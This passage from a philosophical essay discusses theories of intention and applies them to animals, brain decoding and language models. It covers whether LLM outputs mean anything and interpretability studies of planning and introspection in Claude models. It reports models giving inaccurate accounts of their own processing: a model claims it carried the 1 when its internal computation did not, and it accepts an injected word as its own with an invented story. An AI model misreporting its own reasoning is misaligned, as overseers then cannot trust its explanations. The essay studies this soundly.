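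Neither picture of intention can decide that question. On both views, the father could have killed his son knowingly without aiming to kill him. Whether the law should call him a murderer depends on how much blame he deserves. Discussing a professor who unknowingly insults a student, Speaks suggests that we may hold people responsible for effects they should have foreseen without pretending that they intended them. Courts could treat oblique intention the same way, and admit that they punish some people as severely as intentional killers because what they did is as bad, not because it shows the same state of mind.

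### The cat and the bird

We cannot ask a cat what it intends, but Anscombe said in section 47 that a cat stalking a bird intends to catch it. She did not think that the cat *expresses* this intention. Wittgenstein had written that the natural expression of an intention is a cat stalking a bird, and she objected that one might as well say that a car's stalling expresses its being about to stop. For Anscombe, expressing an intention requires words or gestures with a conventional meaning. Richter explains that we ordinarily call something an expression only when it is distinct from what it expresses. A person can have an intention without announcing it, or announce one she doesn't have, but the cat's intention to catch the bird is not separate from its stalking in this way.

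The cat can't tell us what it is doing, so we might still worry that we are merely reading our own ideas into its movements. Anscombe discussed a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed and gets stuck in birdlime, a glue that trappers use. She said that the bird intentionally landed on the twig but not in the lime. Richard Moran and Martin Stone think that such descriptions are ours and not the bird's. Martin Gustafsson objects that animal intentions would then be a fiction. He thinks we can avoid this result by considering what is good for birds of that species.

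Richter rejects Gustafsson's solution, because we can see that a dog is trying to eat chocolate even though it is poisonous to dogs. To find out what an animal is after, we should watch what it goes for and when it stops. This is sensible advice, and following it can reveal that the animal has made a mistake, as when a dog barks up an empty tree. It works less well for more elaborate aims. However long we watch, we may not be able to tell whether a dog that brings back a stick wants the praise, the game or the stick.

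Richter also says that it makes no sense to ascribe an intention to an animal whose behaviour shows no sign of it. The constitutive view would lead us to expect this, because an animal cannot put into words a plan that it is not acting on. Someone who holds the inner-state view should be less sure. If an intention is a state that guides later conduct, a crow might have one while sitting still on a branch, and we would have to find out by experiment whether it does.

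### What would looking inside add?

Neuroscientists have tried to detect intentions directly. The best-known early attempt is *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007) by John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues. Eight volunteers each lay in a scanner that measured changes in blood flow in the brain. On each trial, the volunteer privately chose whether to add or subtract two numbers that had not yet appeared. Several seconds later the numbers appeared, followed by four possible answers, and the volunteer pressed a button to pick one.

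The researchers trained a program to identify which of the two choices a volunteer had made from patterns of brain activity during the delay, before the volunteer had anything to calculate. Using activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, the program was right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The volunteers had made no visible movement that revealed their choice. This is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing inside people corresponds to their intentions, although Anscombe did not hold that view.

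To train the program, the researchers had to know which scans went with adding and which with subtracting, and they worked this out from the volunteers' answers. The four options included both the sum and the difference, so a volunteer who saw 40 and 12 and picked 52 must have been adding. The researchers called the earlier pattern an intention to add because the volunteer went on to add.

Duff had argued many years before that to discover that a certain brain state is pain, someone must first be able to tell, without looking at the brain, when people are in pain. The same is true of intentions, and it limits what a scan could teach us about what an intention *is*. But a scan might still correct a judgment that we based on conduct. Physicians first identified fever by touch and by how ill people looked, and a thermometer can now show that a patient with a cool forehead has a fever. A reliable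 enough scanner might similarly reveal that a volunteer had meant to subtract and pressed the wrong button. We would trust it because it had agreed with what people did in many clearer cases.

Since 2007 the most impressive progress has come from electrodes inside the skull, which pick up much finer signals than a scanner. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in the journal *Cell* that they had decoded silent speech from the motor cortex of people with severe paralysis. Participants imagined saying sentences, and the system identified the words with up to 74 per cent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000. It sometimes picked up numbers while participants silently counted shapes on a screen. To guard against eavesdropping, the researchers devised a password that participants could think of to switch the decoder on.

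Here too the researchers needed an independent way to know what the signals meant, and mostly they had told the participants which words to imagine. Engineers face a similar problem when they set up an implant that moves a cursor. They commonly show the user a target, ask her to aim at it, and assume she is trying to move the cursor towards it.

Implants that decode silent speech come closest to reading the little speeches to oneself that Anscombe mocked. Suppose a perfect implant recorded the man at the pump saying to himself, "I am only doing my job." The transcript would show that he thought these words, but to find out whether he also meant to poison the household, an investigator would still have to ask who hired him and what he would have done if the water had been clean.

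## Do a language model's sentences need an intention to mean something?

In "Against Theory" (1982), an essay about literary interpretation, Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine a woman walking on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. As she reads it, a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza. Writers have since used the scene to argue about language models, AI systems trained on text to produce more text.

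### The poem on the beach

Knapp and Michaels thought that the walker could explain the marks in only two ways. Either an agent capable of intentions, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, wrote them, or erosion and percolation produced them by accident. If they were an accident, the marks only resemble words, and there is no poem. Knapp and Michaels concluded that what a text means and what its author intended are the same thing, so nobody can first work out the meaning and then ask whether the author intended it.

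This is the constitutive view applied to writing. But someone who holds the inner-state view can also deny that the marks left by the waves are language, since no thought of Wordsworth's or anyone else's caused them. They lack the right origin, as a forged banknote does. So even if the wave poem shows that language requires intention, it leaves open whether an intention is an inner state or part of the action.

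Toril Moi, a literary critic influenced by Wittgenstein and Cavell, objects that the walker immediately recognises the words as words, and even as a poem. Moi asks how she is supposed to turn them back into mere marks without making herself forget what she has just read. Lisa Siraganian (2021) replies in *Against Theory, now with bots!* that anyone who reads the marks has already taken them to be intended, whatever they say they are doing. Siraganian also quotes Stanley Fish's example of a rock that appears to have the word "help" carved into it. Fish says that once you decide erosion made the marks, you lose all interest in interpreting them.

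Fish is right that you would stop looking for someone in trouble, but it doesn't follow that you could no longer read the word. The philosopher Kendall Walton, whom Mallory (2023) quotes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, imagines cracks in a rock that spell out a story beginning "Once upon a time there were three bears". We could enjoy the story in much the usual way while knowing that nobody wrote it. Siraganian might answer that we would be imagining an author, but we can imagine an author without believing in one.

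Identifying meaning with intention also makes mistakes hard to describe. *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, a criticism of Michaels, interprets him as holding that what I do is what I intend to do, and therefore that nobody who acts can fail to act on her intention. But Anscombe's shopper does fail when he means to buy butter and puts margarine in his basket. A woman makes the same sort of mistake if she means to invite her friends for Thursday but writes "Tuesday". Her friends arrive on Tuesday because that is what the word means, even though she meant Thursday.

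The opposite case is an intention that leaves no trace. In *Interchange I*, an exchange with Michaels, Henry Staten imagines telling a student in a perfectly serious tone that he is the smartest in the class, while thinking him a moron. In this imagined case, Staten gives the student an A and nobody ever suspects irony. Staten regards the private irony as a curious fact about the speaker's psychology that has nothing to do with meaning. Anscombe would probably have agreed, since she thought that what people silently tell themselves rarely changes what they are doing.

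Knapp and Michaels mention computers only briefly. They think there is no language without intention, so they say the only real issue is whether computers can have intentions. Siraganian adds that this is an empirical question, and in 2021 the answer still seemed to be no.

### Free speech for Siri

Siraganian was writing against *Robotica* (2018), in which the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argue that the US Constitution should protect the output of search engines and voice assistants as speech. They call this output "intentionless free speech", an idea they adapt from reader-response criticism, a 1970s school which held that readers give texts their meaning. In their version of the beach, the tide leaves a peace symbol in the sand at a time of political unrest. They think it doesn't matter whether a person, an ocean or a robot produced the symbol, because its value lies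 in what it means to whoever sees it.

Siraganian objects that this would protect far too much. If Siri answered every question with a conspiracy theory about Satan-worshippers, and the average person found that useful, the Constitution would protect those answers. Her deeper objection relies on Anscombe's question "Why?". It makes no sense to ask what reason the ocean had for producing a peace symbol, so the ocean had no intention, and without an intention it isn't an agent. She thinks Collins and Skover contradict themselves when they speak of an agent that intends nothing.

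Anscombe's question clearly distinguishes the ocean from a person, but Siri falls in between. When a navigation app tells a driver to turn left, someone can sensibly ask why. The answer might be that there is an accident ahead and the company wants its customers to avoid the queue. This is the company's reason, not the app's. Anscombe's test therefore suggests that the instruction is the company's action, which would help a company claim the app's output as its own speech. Siraganian, who has also written critically about corporate personhood, would be unlikely to welcome this conclusion.

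In a note she rejects causal accounts of intention, which she attributes to Davidson and Dennett. Her conclusion about Siri would hold even on Davidson's account, because a voice assistant in 2021 had little like the beliefs and desires that his theory requires. Dennett's intentional stance makes it easier to attribute intentions to software, and the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White drew on it in 2011 to argue that software could be a legal agent. These arguments don't settle what the law should protect. Collins and Skover point out that American courts protect advertisements largely for the sake of the people who see them, and could protect search results for the same reason without deciding whether anybody meant them.

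### Which bat?

The philosophers of language Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) develop the argument about computers in much more detail in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their two premises are that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention fixes what "bat" means here, even though everyone else interprets it differently. They extend the point to all words, because any string of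 marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada, and Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking.

They think Sita's intention can be implicit, consisting in a connection between her thoughts and her behaviour. She means the animal because a thought about an animal explains why she says "bat". She doesn't have to perform a separate mental act each time she speaks.

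Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions because of how the models work. Software cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each a number. The model receives the same number for "bat" whether the text is about animals or cricket, and it could do the same kind of mathematics on tokens that stood for proteins. Developers train it to predict the next token, so if it intends anything, it intends to make that prediction. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes there. A model, they say, has no memories of either place and only calculates which tokens are likely to follow.

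A language model starts with the same number for "bat" whether the text is about caves or cricket, but it converts that number into a list of further numbers and adjusts them to fit the surrounding words, so the result differs between the two. Developers also train chatbots beyond predicting text, by rewarding whole answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. These facts remove much of the evidence that models can't have intentions, but they don't prove that models have them.

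Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold a sensible form of the inner-state view, on which an intention need not be conscious. On the constitutive view, their evidence is mostly irrelevant. Anscombe argued that we can't tell what a man is doing from the contractions of his muscles. Similarly, a description of Sita's nerve cells wouldn't mention bats. We would find out which kind of bat she meant from what she was doing, such as asking for a towel to catch it in or warning people not to frighten it.

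They also discuss a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and replies that a bat can. They insist there is no fact about which kind of bat the reply is about. Anyone who accepts Anscombe's account of the man at the pump will find this hard to believe. The pipes make his pumping a case of filling the cistern, and the question about mammals similarly seems to make this a reply about animals.

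But the pipes only help because the man is doing something, whereas Wittgenstein's leaves aren't, however well their remarks fit the wind. If a language model is like the leaves, typing a question above its output can't make the output an answer. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion might also be true on the constitutive view, but they would need to argue that the model isn't doing anything, and the way it handles tokens doesn't show that.

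### Peano and the aardvark

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think a speaker's intentions contribute very little to what her words refer to. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The proof was Gödel's. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something about Peano, though it is false. The name she uses refers to him because she picked it up from people who used it for him.

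Language models also learn their words from people who used those words for a purpose. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If speakers also need an intention, it must be a very slight one that they could not put into words, little more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models can't.

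Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke, the philosopher whose work on names Mandelkern and Linzen rely on. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark no longer uses the name to refer to the emperor. So borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They add that an intention to speak English would not settle which bat Sita had in mind.

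Steffen Koch proposed an even weaker condition, that the speaker must not intend to use the name differently from the people she got it from. A language model with no intentions would meet this condition. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds it too weak. Green's reason is that if a woman who has mentioned Barack Obama several times says she had no intention of referring to anyone, we start to doubt that she was referring to him.

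The slight intention is about as minimal as an inner state can be, but on the constitutive view we don't need even that, because it looks like the extra feature Anscombe tried to do without. When Lucy tells her teacher what she read, she is already using "Peano" as the website used it. She needn't also intend to belong to a community. The aardvark's owner differs from her in what he does with the name, such as shouting it at feeding time. This makes it easier to show that Lucy's words mean something, but it doesn't help with a language model, since we now have to ask whether the model is telling anyone anything.

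### What the engineers had in mind

The necessary intentions might instead belong to people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's idea that models borrow names as Lucy does. It argues that training uses people's posts as data about which words follow which, much as a person can count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. But ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, because its designers made it to produce true answers.

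The essay compares ChatGPT with simpler devices. A thermostat displays a truth when it shows the temperature, though it intends nothing. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive automatic messages from their bank. Each "Samuel" in those messages refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. But the essay says that if something exactly like ChatGPT came into existence by accident, without training on human writing, it would be no better than the poem on the beach.

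This proposal is modest and believable. It doesn't require an engineer to think about each message because, according to the essay, the bank and its customers share a standing intention that is not a state of any individual's mind. But it still places the intention outside the sentence and before it.

The engineers are intentionally running a service that answers questions in English, but they are not intentionally telling a particular schoolgirl that bats are mammals, because they don't know she has asked. Anscombe's director knows where the staircase is because he ordered the workmen to put it there, but no engineer ordered the sentence about bats. The engineers' intentions therefore explain why the output is in English and why it is supposed to be true, but not which bat or which Samuel it is about. This is easy to overlook in the bank's case because each Samuel typed his own name into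 a form.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a different difficulty. One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's sentences meant anything. A defender could compare the two models to identical clocks, one on a kitchen wall and one on a film set. Only the kitchen clock is there to tell people the time, but anyone who can read a clock can see that the other's hands point to ten past four.

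### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald begin with the idea that a language model passes on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the page blew into a faulty machine and was copied by accident. They call such meaning derivative.

Language models also write new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how a new sentence can get its meaning from old ones. They imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program copied each word and preserved the grammar. A program that picked single words at random might also produce a sentence, but only by chance, and they would not count the result as meaningful. They think language models are more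 like the first program, because the models reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if people had spoken a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, training would have produced the same model. They infer that the model isn't sensitive to whether its text is intelligible. But a photocopier would also have made the same copies in that case, and they accept that photocopies usually mean something. The copies would have meant something different, and perhaps the model's sentences would have too.

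Lederman and Mahowald's own doubts about derivative meaning concern new names. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, became increasingly paranoid, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think the name refers to Robespierre. Probably nobody had ever called him that before, in which case the name can't have acquired its reference from the training text.

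Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name's reference could come from the people who trained the model, built it, prompted it or read its output. None of these sources seems to explain every case. If a random process had happened to type the same prompt, the name would apparently still have referred to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for him. According to interpretationism, which they associate with Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They conclude that anyone who gives this theory some credence should take the example as some evidence that language models have intentions.

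The example is less clear-cut than they suggest. The Abbé Sieyès, who wrote the most famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, outlived the Terror by forty years. Two other members of the Committee, Saint-Just and Couthon, were guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. The model may have been describing Robespierre and got a detail slightly wrong, or it may have been describing no one in particular and kept adding details that suited a French revolutionary.

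On the inner-state view, there should already be a fact about whether the model intends to describe Robespierre when the name "Starlight" first appears. The text is evidence of such a state, as Lederman and Mahowald's argument requires, but looking inside the model might provide better evidence against it. On the constitutive view, we should ask what the model was doing over the whole conversation. If it went on to say that Starlight came from Arras and corrected the remark about the pamphlet, that would help to show that it was describing Robespierre. Interpretationists would look for the same evidence, but they require only that attributing the intention explains what the model does. Anscombe also thought that an agent normally knows what she is doing, and a good explanation of the text doesn't establish that the model has this knowledge.

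### Words without a speaker

Green thinks that many of these arguments confuse two kinds of meaning. Linguistic meaning is what words conventionally mean in a community, and speaker meaning is what a person is trying to communicate. Suppose Green repeats the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. He doesn't mean anything by it, but the sentence still means that the dog barks. Austin used the term "phatic act" for merely uttering words as words of a certain language.

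Green says that dust that happened to settle in the shape of "Mbwa anabweka" would contain no words, because the way it settled did not depend on grammar. A language model's output does depend on grammar, in great detail, so Green concludes that the model produces real words with their usual meanings, whether or not it intends or understands anything.

This is the best answer to Knapp and Michaels because it shows that they left out a possibility. They contrasted a text that someone meant with the accidental effect of a mechanical process. A language model may be a mechanical process, but it doesn't produce English by accident. If the walker came back the next day, the wave would not leave another poem, whereas the model consistently produces English sentences because its developers trained it on those of English speakers.

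Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, also denies that every meaningful utterance needs its own intention. A registrar's "I now pronounce you" depends more on an office and a ceremony than on what the registrar has in mind. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" without meaning to tell anybody, a passer-by can still read the note and take an umbrella. Leighton thinks a model's statement that Paris is the capital of France works similarly, since people can draw conclusions from it and challenge it, and the model will adjust what it says in response. But Leighton doesn't think a model can treat the statement as a commitment it has to answer for.

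Hattiangadi and Schoubye could bring up Sita again, because shared use allows two meanings of "bat" and doesn't determine which one applies. In most conversations the context will. Where it doesn't, the natural conclusion is that the model's sentence is ambiguous rather than meaningless, just as an ambiguous headline has two meanings even if the editor never noticed.

They could also say that conventions exist only because people mean things by their words. Green agrees that linguistic meaning is an abstraction from large patterns of communication. If nobody had ever meant anything by "bat", the word would mean nothing. But words can mean something on an occasion when nobody means anything by them. Similarly, Anscombe thinks people can sometimes act for no particular reason, although they couldn't always do so.

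This position doesn't depend on either view of intention. If a sentence can have its linguistic meaning without anyone intending it, we don't need to look for an inner state behind the sentence or an action that it belongs to. The position also makes part of Mallory's theory unnecessary. Mallory accepts that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and thinks that we treat it as meaningful in a game of make-believe. When Siri answers that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, we can learn something by playing along, just as we can learn where an Italian town is by imagining Italy as a boot. If Green is right, we don't have to pretend that "Ouagadougou" names a city, though we may still be pretending that Siri is *telling* us something.

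People use words to tell, promise and lie, and shared use alone can't show that a language model does these things. The difference between what words mean and what someone does with them matters when a person relies on a chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about refunds. The passenger understood the chatbot's words correctly. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for them and ordered it to pay compensation, without having to decide whether the chatbot had intended anything.

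## Can intentions be found inside an AI system?

Lederman and Mahowald had only GPT-4's text as evidence when they asked whether it meant "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. Researchers at an AI company can also record everything that happens inside a model while it writes, and anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public. If an intention is an inner state, they might hope to find it in those recordings.

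### What researchers can measure and change

A language model converts each token into a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through dozens of layers. Each layer adjusts the list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the final result to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call the numbers computed during a particular run "activations".

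Researchers can read every activation in a model exactly, whereas a brain scanner gives only a blurred picture. They can also rerun the model on the same text with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a person. But the activations are unlabelled numbers, and the hard part is working out how they relate to things such as rabbits or bread.

One way to look for an intention inside a model is to compare its activations across runs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the activations of several of Anthropic's Claude models just before they answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted their average activations for the same request about 100 other words. This left a pattern associated with bread in particular. Researchers can add such a pattern to the activations while the model is doing something unrelated, which they call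 injection or steering. If the model then starts to talk about bread, the pattern can cause such talk and doesn't merely accompany it.

Another way is to train a simpler network to imitate parts of the original with only a few units active at a time. Researchers can often name what these units, called features, respond to, and can trace how one feature affects another. Because the imitation is imperfect, they test their findings by changing activations in the original model.

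### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this second method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or picked a rhyme first and written towards it.

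Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although that doesn't rhyme. They tried such injections on 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word about 70 per cent of the time.

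In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler technique that they could apply to many models. Steering a model beforehand could change the rhyme it later produced or its answer to a question.

Nobody could have learned this from the couplet, since a poet who improvised might have written the same words. But a rhyme doesn't have to be planned to be intentional. A poet who finds a rhyme only on reaching the end of the line also rhymes on purpose, like Austin's driver, who can see only the next stretch of road. The "rabbit" pattern looks more like an intention for the future. If the researchers had switched the computer off after the first line, the pattern would have existed without a second line, like the intention of the woman who died before she could open the window.

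### Williams's five marks

The philosopher Iwan Williams asks how closely such patterns resemble human intentions in his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?". He doesn't offer a definition. He takes five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions, relying heavily on Bratman, and checks the patterns against each of them. He explained them in an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*

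- **Directive function.** An intention has the job of changing the world to fit it, as when I put beer in the fridge.
- **Distality.** I can intend to click my fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- **Abstraction.** I can intend to get a well-paid job without having a particular job in mind.
- **Commitment.** An intention settles a choice and resists reconsideration, as Bratman's plans do.
- **Planning.** An intention leads to further intentions about the means and rules out conflicting ones.

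Besides the rhyme features, Williams considers what Eric Todd and colleagues call function vectors. A model given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will continue with "down". Todd and colleagues found a pattern of activations that represents the task of giving opposites. When they added this pattern to a model's activations as it processed the single word "common", the model produced "rare". They found other patterns for translating English into Spanish and for matching countries with their capitals.

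| Mark | What researchers have found in models | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Adding or suppressing a pattern changes what the model writes | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | "Rabbit" is active several words before the model writes it | Fairly strong |
| Abstraction | One pattern serves for opposites in general | Fairly strong |
| Planning | "Rabbit" influences the words that lead up to it | Fairly strong for rhymes |
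| Commitment | "Rabbit" and "habit" are active together | Weakest |

Williams therefore concludes that these patterns resemble intentions in more ways than one might expect, but also differ from them in important ways. He suspects that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether models have intentions.

The complications about directive function concern how the patterns arose. Animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive. In the first stage of training, a language model only predicts text that people have written. The "rabbit" pattern may have developed because it helps predict how poems continue, in which case its power to direct the model's own writing is a side effect. Developers later train some models on the models' own answers, and there a pattern may persist because of what it leads the model to write. So Williams thinks the patterns may have a directive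 function in the full sense in some models but not in others.

Anscombe's distinction between a prediction and an expression of intention applies here too. We can't tell from the activations alone whether "rabbit" is on the shopper's list or the detective's. We also need to know what happens when the model produces the wrong word.

An intention would commit the model to one ending, but nothing seems to have settled the choice. "Rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" all influence the line at once. Software also picks each word partly at random, so the same model might end the line with "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on others.

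Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that people often pursue one plan while keeping themselves free to switch to another. Having a Plan B can affect how someone carries out Plan A, much as "habit" affects a line that ends in "rabbit". This is true of people, but a traveller who buys a refundable ticket to Denmark in case she has to go to Thailand has still decided on Denmark. The rhyme experiment doesn't show that the model has decided on "rabbit" and is keeping "habit" in reserve, because the model may only be leaning towards "rabbit".

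The player in Bratman's video game may be a better comparison, since he hits one target intentionally without, strictly speaking, having intended to hit either. Similarly, a model could end its line with "rabbit" intentionally, if it can do anything intentionally, without having been committed to that word beforehand. Besides, once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", hardly any other rhyme makes sense, so the commitment that Williams failed to find in the activations may come from the words already written.

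### Asking the model what it meant

An agent who has intentions can normally say what she is doing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic with the computation they could trace inside it. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the sum, while another determines from the 6 and the 9 that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

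The model was right that it was adding, but it wrongly said that it had carried the 1. Schoolbooks explain addition that way, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from texts like them. A mistake of this kind need not show that the model doesn't know what it is doing. People who swim the butterfly don't know which muscles they use, and the two sets of features might be like those muscles. However, people carry the 1 on purpose and can give a reason for doing so. A woman who saw at a glance that the answer was 95 and then said that she had carried the 1 would be describing a step she never took.

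In the introspection study, Lindsey asked models whether they had meant to say something, a question much closer to Anscombe's. Lindsey first asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", then filled in its answer with an unrelated word, "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident, Claude Opus 4.1 typically apologised and said it was an accident.

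Lindsey then reran the conversation, but injected the "bread" pattern while the model was processing the sentence about the painting, before the word "bread" appeared. This time the model accepted "bread" as intended. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) reports that the model gave as its reason that it had been thinking of a short story in which the word came after a line about a crooked painting.

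Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. The models disowned the word less often after Lindsey injected the matching pattern, and Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect. Lindsey also injected patterns for unrelated words as a comparison. Injecting the matching pattern later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect.

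The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations. It can't have relied only on rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with paintings. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word that appeared with a stored prediction of what it was going to say. Lindsey also calls this prediction an "intention", since software normally picks the model's next word from its predictions.

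This has some merit. If the model were only predicting, "bread" would show that its prediction was wrong, and it ought to correct the prediction, as the detective corrects his list. Instead it treats the word as the mistake, much as the shopper treats the margarine in his basket. But the model has learned from text by people who apologise when they say something odd, so its apology alone is weak evidence.

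The injected version counts against treating the model's answer as practical knowledge. The model accepted a word it had not produced because of a pattern it had not formed. It was like someone who checks her diary to find out what she planned, not knowing that somebody else has written in it. The experiment therefore fits Anscombe's account less well than Sarah Paul's, on which we infer what we are doing from our intentions.

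People can make a similar mistake. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for a reason. The volunteers usually didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. These mistakes don't show that the volunteers never chose anything, so the model's invented short story doesn't prove that it never means anything either.

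### Later tests

Follow-up studies have mostly concerned another of Lindsey's experiments. Lindsey told models that a "thought" might be injected and asked whether they could detect one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar ability in Qwen-32B, a Chinese model whose weights are public. The model usually answered that nothing had happened, but the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed that the injection had registered. Results with larger models depended heavily on what the researchers told them first. After reading a document about introspection in models, Qwen-72B reached 88.6 per cent accuracy in one version of the test, while Llama-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

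Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without changing its activations. Four publicly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the researchers had told them to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect only that something is unusual. They could not repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't access those models' activations.

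This criticism applies less to the "bread" experiment, where noticing that something is wrong is most of the task. But Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be right every time without monitoring anything as its own state. In the same way, a mechanism that compared a stored word with the word on the page could produce "That was an accident" even if the model had no notion of meaning something.

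In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how language models respond to their own writing by measuring how widely they spread probability across possible next words. By this measure, the predictions of models trained as assistants were three to four times more certain when the models read their own answers than when they read other text. For models with only the first stage of training, there was barely any difference. When an assistant model received an open-ended request, its topic was largely settled before it wrote its first word. If the researchers then made it begin on a different topic, its predictions became less certain.

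Settling on a topic in advance is closer to Bratman's commitment than anything in the rhyme experiment, but it could still be mere habit, as when a man orders the same lunch every day without planning to. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models can report when someone else has filled in the start of their answer. They found that the mechanism behind these reports operates only when needed and is separate from the one that makes the models adjust their writing. If they are right, the models differ from Anscombe's agent, who expresses the same knowledge that guides her action.

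### Would it have acted differently?

Some researchers define intention without mentioning activations. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), the computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues start from the idea that we intend the outcomes we act to bring about. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other choice would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

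Suppose a video service uses a program to choose whether to show a user a cliffhanger or a documentary. The program gets 10 points if she keeps watching, but loses 2 points in fees if it shows the cliffhanger. She will keep watching only if she gets the cliffhanger, and then she will also go to bed late.

| What we suppose | Points for the cliffhanger | Points for the documentary | Better choice |
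|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is secure | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Cliffhanger |
| She will keep watching anyway | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 | Documentary |
| She will go to bed late anyway | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Cliffhanger |

The program intends her to keep watching, because if she were going to keep watching whatever it showed, it would do better to show the documentary. It doesn't intend her to go to bed late, because it would make the same choice if she were going to bed late whatever it showed.

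Sometimes an agent has two reasons for an action. Suppose the cliffhanger also leads the user to click on an advertisement, and the click is worth 5 points, so showing the cliffhanger earns 13. The documentary would earn 10 if we secured only the watching and 5 if we secured only the click, so the agent would still choose the cliffhanger in either case. If we secured both, the documentary would earn 15 and the agent would choose it instead. So the definition has to let us secure several outcomes together, and it then counts both as intended.

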